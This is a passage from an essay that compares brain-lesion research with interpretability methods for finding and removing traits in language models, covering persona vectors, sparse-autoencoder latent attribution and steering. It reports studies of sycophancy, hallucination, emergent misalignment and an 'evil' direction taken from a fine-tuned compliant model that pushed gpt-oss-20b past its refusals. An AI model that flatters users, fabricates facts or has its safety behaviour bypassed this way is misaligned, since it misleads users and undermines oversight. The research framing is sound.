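Two parts can be removed in two orders. Removing A first reduces the behaviour by 0, and then removing B reduces it by 1. Removing B first swaps these values. Each part's average contribution is therefore (0 + 1)/2 = ½, and the two contributions add up to the whole behaviour.

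This is fairer than two zeros, but it doesn't show whether removing one part is enough to remove the behaviour, which a developer would need to know. If the behaviour requires both A and B, removing either part first causes a loss of 1 and then removing the other causes a loss of 0, so each part again scores ½.

| How the parts work | Loss from removing A alone | Loss from removing B alone | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each |
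|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| The behaviour needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

If a behaviour needs both of two parts, damaging either one ends it, but if either part is enough, damaging only one has no effect. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at the effects of damaging different combinations of parts as well as the average effects.

If each of n parts can be either damaged or intact, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and natural brain lesions produce few of them. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations, but had only 148 patients in total. They trained a model on the available cases to predict the missing ones, so their Shapley values depend partly on how accurate those predictions are. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which give more than 10⁴³ combinations. A researcher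 could test any one of these, but there are too many to test them all, so the researcher would have to use a sample.

### Lesions in a machine that people understand

Researchers cannot check what they infer from a brain lesion against a known right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor from early home computers, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its "behaviours". They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

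Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Some of these were necessary for a single game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have wrongly concluded that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

The transistors form circuits for simple operations, such as adding two numbers. A particular game may or may not need a particular circuit, but no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed in order to start. It would be a mistake to infer that a transistor was *for* Donkey Kong because two other games could start without it. Testing a fourth game might have been enough to refute that inference.

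Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation, so that each test involved a single function. Isolating one function is difficult in a brain, and it may be difficult for a disposition too. If removing a neuron stopped a language model from mentioning goblins, the neuron might be specific to goblins, or it might help with playful comparisons in general.

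Removing single transistors was also a much cleaner intervention than a stroke, and the chip could not reorganise itself afterwards. The misleading result came from the reasoning and the choice of tests, so better data of the same kind would not have prevented it.

### What lesions did establish

Some findings from lesion studies have nevertheless survived these criticisms. Broca was right that damage to particular parts of the left hemisphere can take away speech, although the areas involved extend beyond the one he identified. In their 2023 guide, Moore and colleagues cite work linking damage to the left insula, a region folded beneath the brain's surface, with poorer spontaneous speech, and a study in which the pattern of stroke damage predicted which type of language disorder a patient had.

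The most famous memory case is Henry Molaison, long known in the research literature as H.M. Surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, and afterwards he had great difficulty forming new memories. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) describe how researchers inferred from this that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring new memories. The inference is about how memories form, so it is compatible with Lashley's view that their storage is distributed across the cortex.

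Genon and colleagues also note that such cases are limited in what they can show, because different brain systems can sometimes produce the same behaviour. A behaviour may therefore have no single area that is both necessary and sufficient for it.

A test can show that someone has lost the ability to speak or to form new memories. Lasting changes of mood have been harder to trace to a particular part of the brain. Depression, anxiety and fatigue are common after brain injury, but Moore and colleagues argue in their guide that mood disorders probably have no critical lesion site, since they also depend on genes, circumstances and stressful events. Studies of depression after brain injury have not agreed on a site. When a study does find a significant location, Moore and colleagues think the result more likely reflects where lesions tend to occur.

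## Have character traits been located in brains, or cut out of them?

In September 1848, Phineas Gage, a railway construction foreman in Vermont, was packing gunpowder into a hole in the rock when it exploded. The blast drove his tamping iron, a rod more than a metre long and about three centimetres thick, in under his left cheekbone and out through the top of his head. He survived, and became the standard example of a man whose character changed because he lost part of his brain. In *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) list his case among those that helped researchers place social inhibition in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes.

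The record from Gage's lifetime is thin. His doctor, John Harlow, published a report in 1848 that dealt mainly with the wound and the recovery. Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon who examined Gage a year later, thought he had recovered in both body and mind. The famous description comes from a second report, which Harlow published in 1868, eight years after Gage died. In it, Harlow describes a capable, well-balanced foreman who became fitful, profane and impatient with advice, so that his employers would not take him back and his friends found him "no longer Gage".

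Later writers claimed that Gage also drank, brawled and couldn't hold a job. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan checked the original documents and found little support for these stories. Gage worked in a stable and then spent about seven years driving coaches in Chile, a job that calls for some reliability, so part of the change may have faded. Nobody examined his brain after he died, so every claim about which tissue the rod destroyed is inferred from his skull, which Harlow obtained years later. The case is evidence that a large frontal injury can change someone's character, at least for a time, but it can't show which part of the damage was responsible.

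### Personality after a head injury

Changes like Gage's are common. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* (Burns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and used 17 of them to estimate how often personality changes. Roughly 29% of patients were diagnosed with a personality disorder resulting from the injury (the abstract gives 29.1% and the main text 28.4%). In studies with broader definitions, the rate of personality change was 68.1%, but Burns and colleagues consider this figure unstable. It rose to 73.7% when they left out one outlying study and fell to 42.5% when they adjusted for possible unpublished results.

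Researchers do not agree on what counts as a personality change. Irritability was the most common sign, appearing in 21 studies, but many studies also counted depression, anxiety or fatigue. In one study, five years after severe injuries, 69% of patients thought their personality had changed and 80% of relatives agreed, but the two groups largely disagreed about which traits were different. Two studies that gave patients a standard personality questionnaire during the first year found few changes.

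The reported changes tend to last. In one group, the share of relatives who reported a change rose from 60% after one year to 74% after five. In another, it fell from 80% to 60% over about a decade. The review also includes a patient with a history similar to Gage's, whom doctors studied 60 years after an iron bar had damaged both frontal lobes. The patient's personality was still clearly changed, but the patient was socially well integrated, largely because of family support.

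Burns and colleagues found no reliable link between particular traits and particular lesion sites. In the case reports they collected, all five patients who had become impulsive had frontal damage, but so did all five who had become apathetic. Head injuries often bruise the frontal lobes, so many case reports will involve frontal damage whatever the patient is like afterwards. To measure the risk that frontal damage changes a person's character, researchers also need to count the people with the same damage who did not change.

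Li, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai*, reviewed the records of 1,027 people who had undergone a forensic assessment after a head injury in a traffic accident. Psychiatrists had attributed a personality disorder to the injury in 287 (52.7%) of the 545 people with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, compared with 53 (11.0%) of the 482 without such damage.

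The risk also rose with the severity of the injury, from 18.0% after mild injuries to 38.7% after moderate and 44.2% after severe ones. Li and colleagues did not adjust the regional comparison for severity, but severity as they graded it can't explain the whole difference. If the site of the damage made no difference among people with equally severe injuries, each regional group's rate would be an average of the three severity rates, so it would lie between 18.0% and 44.2%. The rates of 52.7% and 11.0% are outside that range. Differences in severity within a grade may still matter. The forensic setting may matter too, because some people there have a motive to feign symptoms, though the psychiatrists tried to exclude them.

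The regional risk is therefore probably real. Yet 258 people with frontal or temporal damage had no personality disorder, and 53 people without such damage had one, so damage to these lobes was neither sufficient nor necessary for the disorder. The two lobes also make up roughly half of the cortex, and the diagnosis covers very different changes. The six possible features include outbursts of anger, a declining ability to pursue goals, and altered sexual behaviour. A patient needs any two of the six, so two people can have the same diagnosis with no features in common.

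Suppose twelve separate areas each affect one of these features, and eight of those areas are in the frontal or temporal lobes. Damage to those lobes would then make the diagnosis much more likely, even though there would be no area for personality.

### Lesion network mapping

Lesions in different places might still cause the same symptom because they disrupt the same network. Lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries to find that network without scanning the activity of the patients' own brains. It has three steps:

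1. Researchers mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain.
2. They turn to a connectome, a table of how strongly the activity in each part of the brain rises and falls together with the activity in every other part. The usual one comes from scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest. For each lesion, they look up which regions its location is normally connected to.
3. They combine these maps and look for regions connected to most of the lesions, often at least 75% of them.

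Researchers have used lesion network mapping to propose networks for depression, addiction, psychosis and many other conditions, and several clinical trials use the results to choose where to stimulate the brain. *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, January 2026) argued that most of these maps are much the same.

Their argument is mathematical. Let C(i, r) be the strength of the connection between regions i and r in the standard connectome. If the patients' lesions are in regions i₁, i₂ and so on, then leaving aside thresholds, the map's value at region r is

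LNM(r) = C(i₁, r) + C(i₂, r) + …

The patients affect this sum only by determining which rows of the table go into it. If their lesions are scattered evenly over the brain's R regions, every row appears about equally often, and the sum approaches

LNM(r) ≈ k × [C(1, r) + C(2, r) + … + C(R, r)]

where k is the number of lesions per region. Nothing in the brackets depends on the disorder. They contain the total connectivity of region r in healthy people, which is high for hubs, the regions that connect strongly to many others.

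A hypothetical brain with four regions shows the problem. Region H has a connection strength of 0.6 with each of P, Q and R, which are connected to one another at a strength of only 0.1. If lesions in P and Q cause one disorder, its map gives H a value of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and R a value of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If lesions in Q and R cause another, its map gives H 1.2 and P 0.2. Both maps highlight H, although no lesion touched it, and a researcher might conclude that the two disorders share a circuit centred on H.

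Much the same is true of real maps. When van den Heuvel and colleagues drew sets of 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such studies, the resulting maps correlated at more than 0.62 with the connectome's totals. They also took a published map for lesions that disrupt a person's sense of agency and moved the lesions to random places 1,000 times. The median correlation between the random maps and the original was 0.75 or 0.84, depending on the shuffling method. Across 102 published maps, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal cortex appeared repeatedly, in up to 74% of the maps.

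They also found that nine basic properties of the connectome explained an average of 93% of the variation within the maps they tested, and concluded that the maps contain no substantial information about the disorders. This result is less damaging to the maps than it looks, because those properties include how the connectome divides into networks, so they would also explain much of a map that correctly identified one of those networks. A more informative comparison found that 70 of 78 maps did not differ significantly from what randomly placed lesions would give.

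### The replies

Boes accepted that the method can produce nonspecific results, but said its users already knew this and had ways to deal with it. He told The Transmitter (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*) that researchers can compare patients with well-matched groups whose maps share the same nonspecific pattern, and can test whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients. Fox said clinicians care most about whether a map helps patients, which trials are now testing. Luca Cocchi, who co-wrote the critique, thought the method probably couldn't be saved.

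Shan Siddiqi, a Harvard psychiatrist who has used the method in more than 30 papers, reanalysed his data with Fox and concluded that the findings were specific to each disorder. He objects that the critique left out the specificity tests he and his colleagues apply, which usually compare lesions that cause the symptom with lesions from patients with other disorders (Askham, 2026, *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Van den Heuvel replied that no further test can overcome the basic problem that every map comes from a single connectome. Fox conceded that he and his colleagues had never published clear instructions for the whole analysis.

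The critique points out that in a specificity test, a mixed group of control lesions gives roughly the connectome's totals, so the test measures the same signal as before, but relative to those totals instead of zero. This seems to favour the test, since a researcher would want to subtract the totals. The more serious problem is that the test is easy to pass. In simulations with about 500,000 lesions, 97% of the sets with moderate overlap between lesions produced a significant region in both the specificity test and the earlier test for shared connections. Passing may therefore show only that the lesions cluster somewhere, which stroke lesions do anyway because of how arteries branch.

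Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash took a position between the two sides. They recommended comparing each map with maps from randomly placed lesions, but they also regarded the resemblance to the connectome's general structure as biologically meaningful. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this type in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. For each condition, they moved the lesions to random positions 10,000 times, keeping their sizes, shapes and amount of overlap, and retained only the regions that the real lesions connected to significantly more often than the random ones did. Because random lesions also connect to hubs, the real lesions have to connect to a hub more often than to other regions for it to be retained.

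| Lesion set | Number of lesions or sites | What remained after comparison with random placement |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and the relay that supplies it |
| Amnesia | 43 | Hippocampus and cingulate cortex |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen, a structure deep in the brain |
| Migraine | 11 | Nothing |
| Mixed disorders | 100 | Nothing |
| Artificial lesions | 100 | Nothing |

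These results suggest that the method can sometimes find something specific, but that some published maps, such as the one for migraine, would fail a proper test. The random placements do not follow the arteries, so the test may still favour places where strokes are common. But other evidence also points to the visual cortex and the hippocampus, so the arteries are less likely to explain all of the results.

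Practice has begun to change. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application*, published in July 2026, compares 21 lesions that caused bodily symptoms with 97 other lesions and with randomly placed ones. The debate over older maps continues, and František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who has not used the method, expects the truth to lie between the two camps.

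None of the three conditions that passed Cui and colleagues' random-placement test is a character trait. Aggression comes closer. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) compares 61 lesions that led to aggression with lesions from 22 other syndromes, and reports two distinct patterns of network damage. Even if further studies confirm both patterns, a surgeon would have two networks to consider for one trait, each spread over several regions.

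### Habits and illnesses that surgeons or accidents removed

Some smokers lose their addiction after a brain lesion. Joutsa and colleagues describe work that compared these patients with smokers who kept smoking after a lesion. The difference between the two groups' lesion maps pointed to the insula and an area near the cingulate cortex. Boes recommends this kind of matched comparison. However, when van den Heuvel and colleagues applied the basic version of the mapping method to 100 lesions from patients with mixed symptoms, the result correlated at 0.93 with the basic map for lesions that ended smoking. The patients did stop smoking, but it is less certain that the proposed network explains why.

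Surgeons have also damaged brains on purpose. In 1935, the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating psychiatric patients by having a surgeon destroy some of the fibres connecting the prefrontal cortex to the rest of the brain. Walter Freeman and James Watts developed the operation in the United States as lobotomy, and surgeons performed it on tens of thousands of people. Moniz received a Nobel Prize in 1949.

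Lobotomy could reduce agitation and distress. Delusions and hallucinations often continued, but some patients seemed to mind them less. Many also lost initiative, judgement and emotional warmth, some developed epilepsy, and some died. The evidence for the benefits was poor even by the standards of the time. Moniz reported that 14 of his first 20 patients had recovered or improved, but he followed them only briefly and had no comparison group. Doctors who favoured the operation often judged its results themselves, and a patient who had become quieter could count as a success. Joutsa and colleagues write that many early operations had limited efficacy and unacceptable side effects. Antipsychotic drugs largely replaced lobotomy from the 1950s.

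Lobotomy changed people's characters, but the surgeons were trying to relieve an illness, and the change in character was usually part of the harm. It is poor evidence for or against the idea that a single trait can be removed, because the cuts were far too large to test it.

Later operations damaged much less of the brain. From about 1947, surgeons guided their instruments to a chosen point with a frame fixed to the skull. In a cingulotomy they damage part of the cingulate cortex and nearby fibres, and in a capsulotomy they damage a bundle of fibres deeper in the brain. Some patients with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder or depression improve after such operations, but most of the evidence comes from studies without a control group. In a Brazilian trial that Antonio Lopes and colleagues published in 2014, 16 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder received either a capsulotomy by focused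 radiation or a sham procedure. A minority of the treated group responded within a year, and nobody in the sham group did. This result is promising, but the sample was far too small to establish whether the operation works.

The evidence is much better for tremor. Surgeons can now use focused ultrasound to destroy a small part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, without opening the skull. A large randomised trial confirmed that this reduces essential tremor. However, abnormal sensations and coordination problems each affected about a third of patients. A year later, 9% still had abnormal sensations and 14% still had coordination problems.

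Surgeons can also apply the ultrasound at a lower energy first, which disrupts the target temporarily and shows whether the tremor stops. With deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes, doctors can adjust or switch off the treatment itself. In a direct comparison for tremor, it worked about as well as destroying the tissue and had fewer side effects. The choice between stimulating tissue and destroying it resembles the one between steering a language model and editing its weights.

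### Tics in the original sense

Tourette syndrome causes tics, which are sudden, repeated movements or sounds. Tics are narrower than character traits and much easier to count, so they should be easier to locate in the brain.

*A critical role of action-related functional networks in Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* (2024) combines two kinds of evidence. The first comes from patients with implanted electrodes, whose tics improved to different degrees depending on where the electrodes were. The second is a map made by applying lesion network mapping to 22 brain lesions after which people developed tics. The lesions were traced from pictures in published case reports. The study attributes an important role to two networks involved in controlling actions, one of which has its main centres in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.

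The critique applies to the lesion map, which was made from 22 lesions and a standard connectome. If that many lesions are widely scattered, the map will mostly reflect the connectome's totals. The method also tends to identify the insula and anterior cingulate whatever the condition. A map made from 22 random lesions might therefore have supported the same conclusion, and randomly relocating the real lesions would test this.

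The stimulation evidence is somewhat better protected because it depends on differences in how much patients improved. But looking up each electrode's connections in a standard connectome still limits the possible patterns. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that one such map, of cognitive decline after stimulation in Parkinson's disease, correlated at 0.92 with the connectome's strongest pattern. The Tourette study repeated its stimulation analysis on a second group of only ten patients.

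Doctors don't need a map to test whether stimulation helps a given patient. They can count the patient's tics with the current on and with it off, ideally without the patient knowing which is which.

### Where the comparison with networks holds

The mistake that van den Heuvel and colleagues describe would be easy to make with a language model. Suppose a researcher finds 20 neurons linked to flattery, traces what each one influences in later layers, and averages the results. If a few directions in the residual stream are so strong that almost any neuron affects them, the average will point to those directions whether or not they have anything to do with flattery. Repeating the procedure with many random sets of 20 neurons would show whether this had happened.

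Other obstacles largely disappear with neural networks. Nobody measured Gage's personality before the accident, and relatives who describe a patient's former character rely on memory, but a developer can give the intact model and the damaged one the same thousand prompts. The developer can also damage as many copies as needed in different ways and undo any cut exactly. A surgeon could not remove one cell in a thousand from a patient's frontal lobe and then put them all back. Lobotomy's failure to remove an illness cleanly is therefore weak evidence about whether a precise cut could remove a habit from a network.

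But human brains have an advantage over networks because evolution and development give them a similar layout. Broca could therefore learn something about other people's speech from the damage to Leborgne's left frontal lobe. Without that similarity, a standard connectome would make no sense. Two language models trained from different random starting weights may use different neurons for the same job, even if they have the same design and behave alike. A researcher who finds the neurons behind a habit in one model may have to start the search again in the next.

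Position is also less related to function in a network than in a brain. Neighbouring parts of the brain often do related work, partly because long connections take up space and energy, so even a crude lesion can impair speech without affecting sight. All the neurons in an MLP layer read from and write to the same residual stream, so a neuron's index has no bearing on its function. The neurons behind a habit could be anywhere in the layer, and there is no equivalent of the frontal lobe in which to start looking for them.

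## Can a trait be found as a direction or feature inside the model?

Researchers looking for a trait usually start with the model's activations, because a neuron's position doesn't indicate what it does. They make the model show the trait and then its opposite, and compare the activations in each case. This comparison can produce either a trait direction or a ranked list of sparse-autoencoder latents.

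### How to compute a trait direction

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced an automated method that needs only the name of a trait and a plain description of it. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions that give the trait a chance to appear.
2. The model under study answers every question under every prompt.
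3. Another model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. Researchers discard answers that don't match their prompt, such as a frank answer to a prompt that asked for flattery.
4. For each remaining answer, researchers average the activations at one layer over the answer's tokens. They then average across the answers that show the trait, do the same for those that don't, and subtract.

In symbols, the direction is

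v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average with the trait and h̄⁻ the average without it. Whatever the two sets of answers share, such as the subjects of the questions, largely cancels out. Anything that tends to accompany the trait does not, so if flattering answers are also more excited, the direction for flattery will include some excitement.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) applied this method to a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. For empathy, one system prompt instructed the model to be compassionate and the opposite prompt instructed it to be detached. A typical question was how to support a friend who had just lost a job. With five pairs of prompts and 40 questions, the model gave 400 answers.

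Every layer has its own version of the direction, so researchers have to choose a layer. *Neural Transparency* compared layers using system prompts that called for each trait at five levels of intensity. For each prompt, it measured how far the model's activations lie along the direction (h·v/|v|). The intended level matched this measurement best at layer 20, where it explained between 73% and 90% of the variation for five of the traits, including empathy and formality. It explained about 56% for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination, perhaps because a model can't easily make things up on request.

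The last step is a steering check. Researchers add αv to the residual stream at the chosen layer and see whether the trait grows stronger as α rises.

### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Anthropic's study focused on these three traits in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with the evil direction made the models discuss unethical acts, and steering with the other two made them flatter the user or invent facts. When a model had a high reading along one of the directions before it began its answer, the answer was also more likely to show that trait.

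Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, ran the same procedure for sycophancy and hallucination on both models and on a larger Qwen model. The unmodified models scored between 4% and 34% for these traits. Subtracting the directions brought every score below 6%. Coherence scores stayed above 89%, except when the researchers subtracted the hallucination direction from Llama, which reduced coherence to 40% at the highest strength.

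These models showed little of either trait to begin with, so removing the traits was a fairly easy test. In a harder test, Anthropic first trained models to acquire the traits. Subtracting the directions afterwards reversed the change but also made the models less capable. Adding a direction during training, which a later section discusses, reduced capability less. Subtraction also has to continue for as long as the model runs, because the weights still produce the trait.

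A model can have a direction for flattery without being inclined to flatter. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for trait directions in copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different stages of training. These copies could only continue text and had no assistant persona, so the researchers had them continue stories about a character called Alex, who was described as, for example, cruel. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour took much longer. Directions from these early copies could still steer the finished assistant.

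Flattery is common in human writing, and a model needs to represent it to predict what a flatterer will say next. If the model represents flattery as a direction in its activations, the disposition to flatter is the tendency of those activations to shift along that direction when the model responds in its own voice. Deleting the direction would therefore weaken the model's ability to portray or recognise flattery as well as its tendency to flatter.

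### Which of 53 traits could be steered

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, computed directions for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They added each direction at increasing strength, scored the answers from 0 to 100, and sorted the traits into three groups:

- Natural traits score at least 70 without steering, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
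- Steerable traits start below 70 and gain at least 10 points.
- Intractable traits start below 70 and gain less than that, or the model won't produce the examples needed to compute a direction.

| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's manner | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and character | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil |
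| Primary-school teacher's manner | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Work as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Hyperbole moved most in both models, gaining 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Hallucination gained 39 in Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy gained 33 in gpt-oss-20b. Patience, trustworthiness and all nine agentic traits, such as curiosity and resourcefulness, hardly moved because the models already showed them. These natural traits seem to be the ones training encouraged. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the clinician's traits were desirable, and these judgements matched the split between natural and other traits in 16 of 17 cases.

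gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so Zeng and colleagues had none to average when computing a direction for evil. They instead computed the direction in a publicly available version of the model, fine-tuned to comply with almost any request, and added it to the original. The average evil score reached 61.6, so a direction may work in a model even when researchers cannot extract it from that model. The standard deviation was 44.4, which suggests that some answers were thoroughly evil and others not evil at all. In some of the failures, the model began to reason towards a harmful answer but then returned to its safety policy.

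The audit has some weaknesses as evidence about removal. A trait that starts at 95 can gain only five points, which may be why some natural traits did not move. The audit included no random directions for comparison, and gpt-oss-20b scored both its own answers and Qwen's. Above all, Zeng and colleagues did not systematically subtract the directions. A developer who wants to remove a trait the model already shows needs to know whether subtracting its direction would reduce it.

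Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with asking for each behaviour in a prompt. Steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower for imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). It also made answers less relevant, with an average relevance score of 44.0, compared with 78.6 or more for prompts. An answer may still score highly for a trait when it doesn't address the question. Trait scores usually peaked at a moderate steering strength, then fell as the text became incoherent.

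### When traits overlap

*PERSONA* (2026) describes the directions for personality traits as approximately at right angles to each other, and adds and subtracts them on that basis. Subtracting 10 units of one direction lowers the reading along another by 10 times the cosine of the angle between them. At right angles the cosine is zero, so the second reading does not change.

Other results suggest that trait directions overlap more. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's trait directions vary mainly along two axes, which correspond to warmth and competence in people's judgements of one another. If rudeness lies largely along the warmth axis, subtracting the rudeness direction could also make the model more agreeable in unintended ways.

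Two directions may not combine as expected, even when the geometry looks favourable. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, but in 40 pairs, including evil with sarcasm, both fell more than 20 points below the level each had reached alone. Both traits in each of these 40 pairs were steerable.

A trained disposition may not lie along the direction of any trait researchers have named. *Social Priors* (2026) examines versions of Qwen3-32B trained to be prosocial or antisocial, and measures how much money they transfer to others. It tests them against an existing set of 240 trait directions and 275 role directions from *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Pushing the trained models back towards the original along the best combination of these directions, at the recommended layer, changed transfers by at most $0.09. No persona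 direction moved the original model's transfers by more than $0.24, compared with a natural gap of $1.66. For a habit like the goblins, a developer would probably do better to compute a direction from examples of the habit itself.

### Ranking latents by attribution

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers search a large set of directions without choosing one in advance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looked for latents whose activity had changed after harmful fine-tuning and tested the candidates by steering. One of them, the "toxic persona" latent, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. But a latent can become more active without causing the behaviour, and selecting candidates by their activity may miss the most important ones.

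Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, proposed a different way to choose them, published by OpenAI in December 2025. They take a prompt and an answer that shows the fault, and ask how much less likely the answer would be if one latent had only its usual level of activity. The exact quantity, for one latent at one token of the prompt, is

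ΔL = L(a·d ← ā·d) − L(a·d)

Here a is the activation vector, d is the latent's direction, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. L is the loss, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. The arrow means the average value replaces the actual one. If ΔL is positive, the latent was making the answer more likely.

Computing this exactly requires a separate run of the model for every latent, and OpenAI typically uses an autoencoder with two million. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore use an approximation called attribution:

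δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The gradient g shows how fast L changes as each entry of a changes, and it needs to be calculated only once for all the latents. For example, suppose a latent's reading is 3 when its average is 1, and L falls by 0.2 for each unit the reading rises. Then δ = 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4, so returning the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4 and cut the answer's probability by about a third. A latent scores highly only if it is unusually active and the answer is sensitive to it. The approximation is poor if the slope changes much between the latent's average and its actual reading.

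Many latents will help to produce any answer at all to a given question. To remove these, the researchers sample a second answer to the same prompt that does not show the fault, and subtract:

Δ = average over pairs of [δ(faulty answer) − δ(acceptable answer)]

with each δ first averaged over the tokens of the prompt. They keep the 100 latents with the highest Δ and test each by steering.

Two ways of choosing latents, by attribution and by differences in activity, were compared on two models. One model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned; the test used 35 pairs of its answers. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have; the test used 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the fault, and many of them had effects outside the typical range for random latents.

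### One latent behind two faults

The same latent came first in both rankings. When the researchers used it to steer well-behaved models upwards, misalignment increased by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than with any other latent they tested. It promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming" and responds most strongly to long, emotional political arguments. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent.

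Suppressing this latent to stop the flattery would probably change the other fault too. That might be welcome, but it means the latent is not specific to flattery, much as the transistors that Donkey Kong needed to run were not specific to that game. Both faults may involve going too far. For example, an inflammatory reply to an angry user could count as both harmful and excessively agreeable. The latent may also help the model write a campaign speech or explain why a political argument is so heated, so suppressing it could make the model worse at both.

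Suppressing it might not be enough, either, because many other latents in the top 100 also affected each fault. The two percentages come from turning this latent up, so they show that doing so is sufficient to increase both faults, but not how much of either would remain without it.

A fault may consist partly of missing or weakened features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* distinguishes latents that drive misalignment from others that seem to protect against it. The strongest protective latents relate to explaining things and giving advice. If harmful training works partly by weakening the protective latents, a developer would have to restore them, which deletion can't do.

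### The same trait under another persona

Researchers usually compute trait directions with the model in its default assistant persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) recomputed them under other personas and found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends substantially on the persona. These differences were consistent and coincided with differences in how well probes and steering worked. A direction that removes flattery from the default assistant may therefore work less well when a user asks the model to play someone else.

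Some directions seem to keep their influence when the model takes on a new persona, though the resulting behaviour can differ. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction for the assistant's preferences between tasks and used it to steer six personas. Steering raised the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average, and every persona responded strongly. But on open-ended prompts, the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

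### Different directions can pass the same test

Even within one persona, a successful steering check does not single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why. For small changes, adding v to the activations changes the output by roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each activation. If there is a vector n that the later layers ignore, so that Jn = 0, then

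J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n steers the model exactly as v does. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever J has any directions of this kind.

In tests of five traits in two models, adding a random perpendicular vector to the trait direction changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations on average. Directions from a second method also gave similar scores, although one pointed more than 120 degrees away from the original. These experiments are weaker evidence than the mathematical argument, because two vectors would also give similar scores if both had very little effect.

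Finding the exact direction matters more for removal than for steering, because a direction that passes the steering check can still be the wrong one to ablate. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, x and y, where x determines how much the model flatters the user and y has no effect on the later layers. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) then has the same effect on the answer. Ablating (1, 0) sets x to 0, which ends the flattery, but ablating (1, 1) replaces x with (x − y)/2. If x was 1 and y was 0, half the flattery remains. If x was 0 and y was −2, x becomes 1, and the model starts to flatter.

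### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Steering with latents has practical problems. Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration used one latent that worked well in a private model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the approach on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers.

The basic result held up. A latent in layer 18 activated on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down made the model leave out the word "coffee" in a sentence about breakfast.

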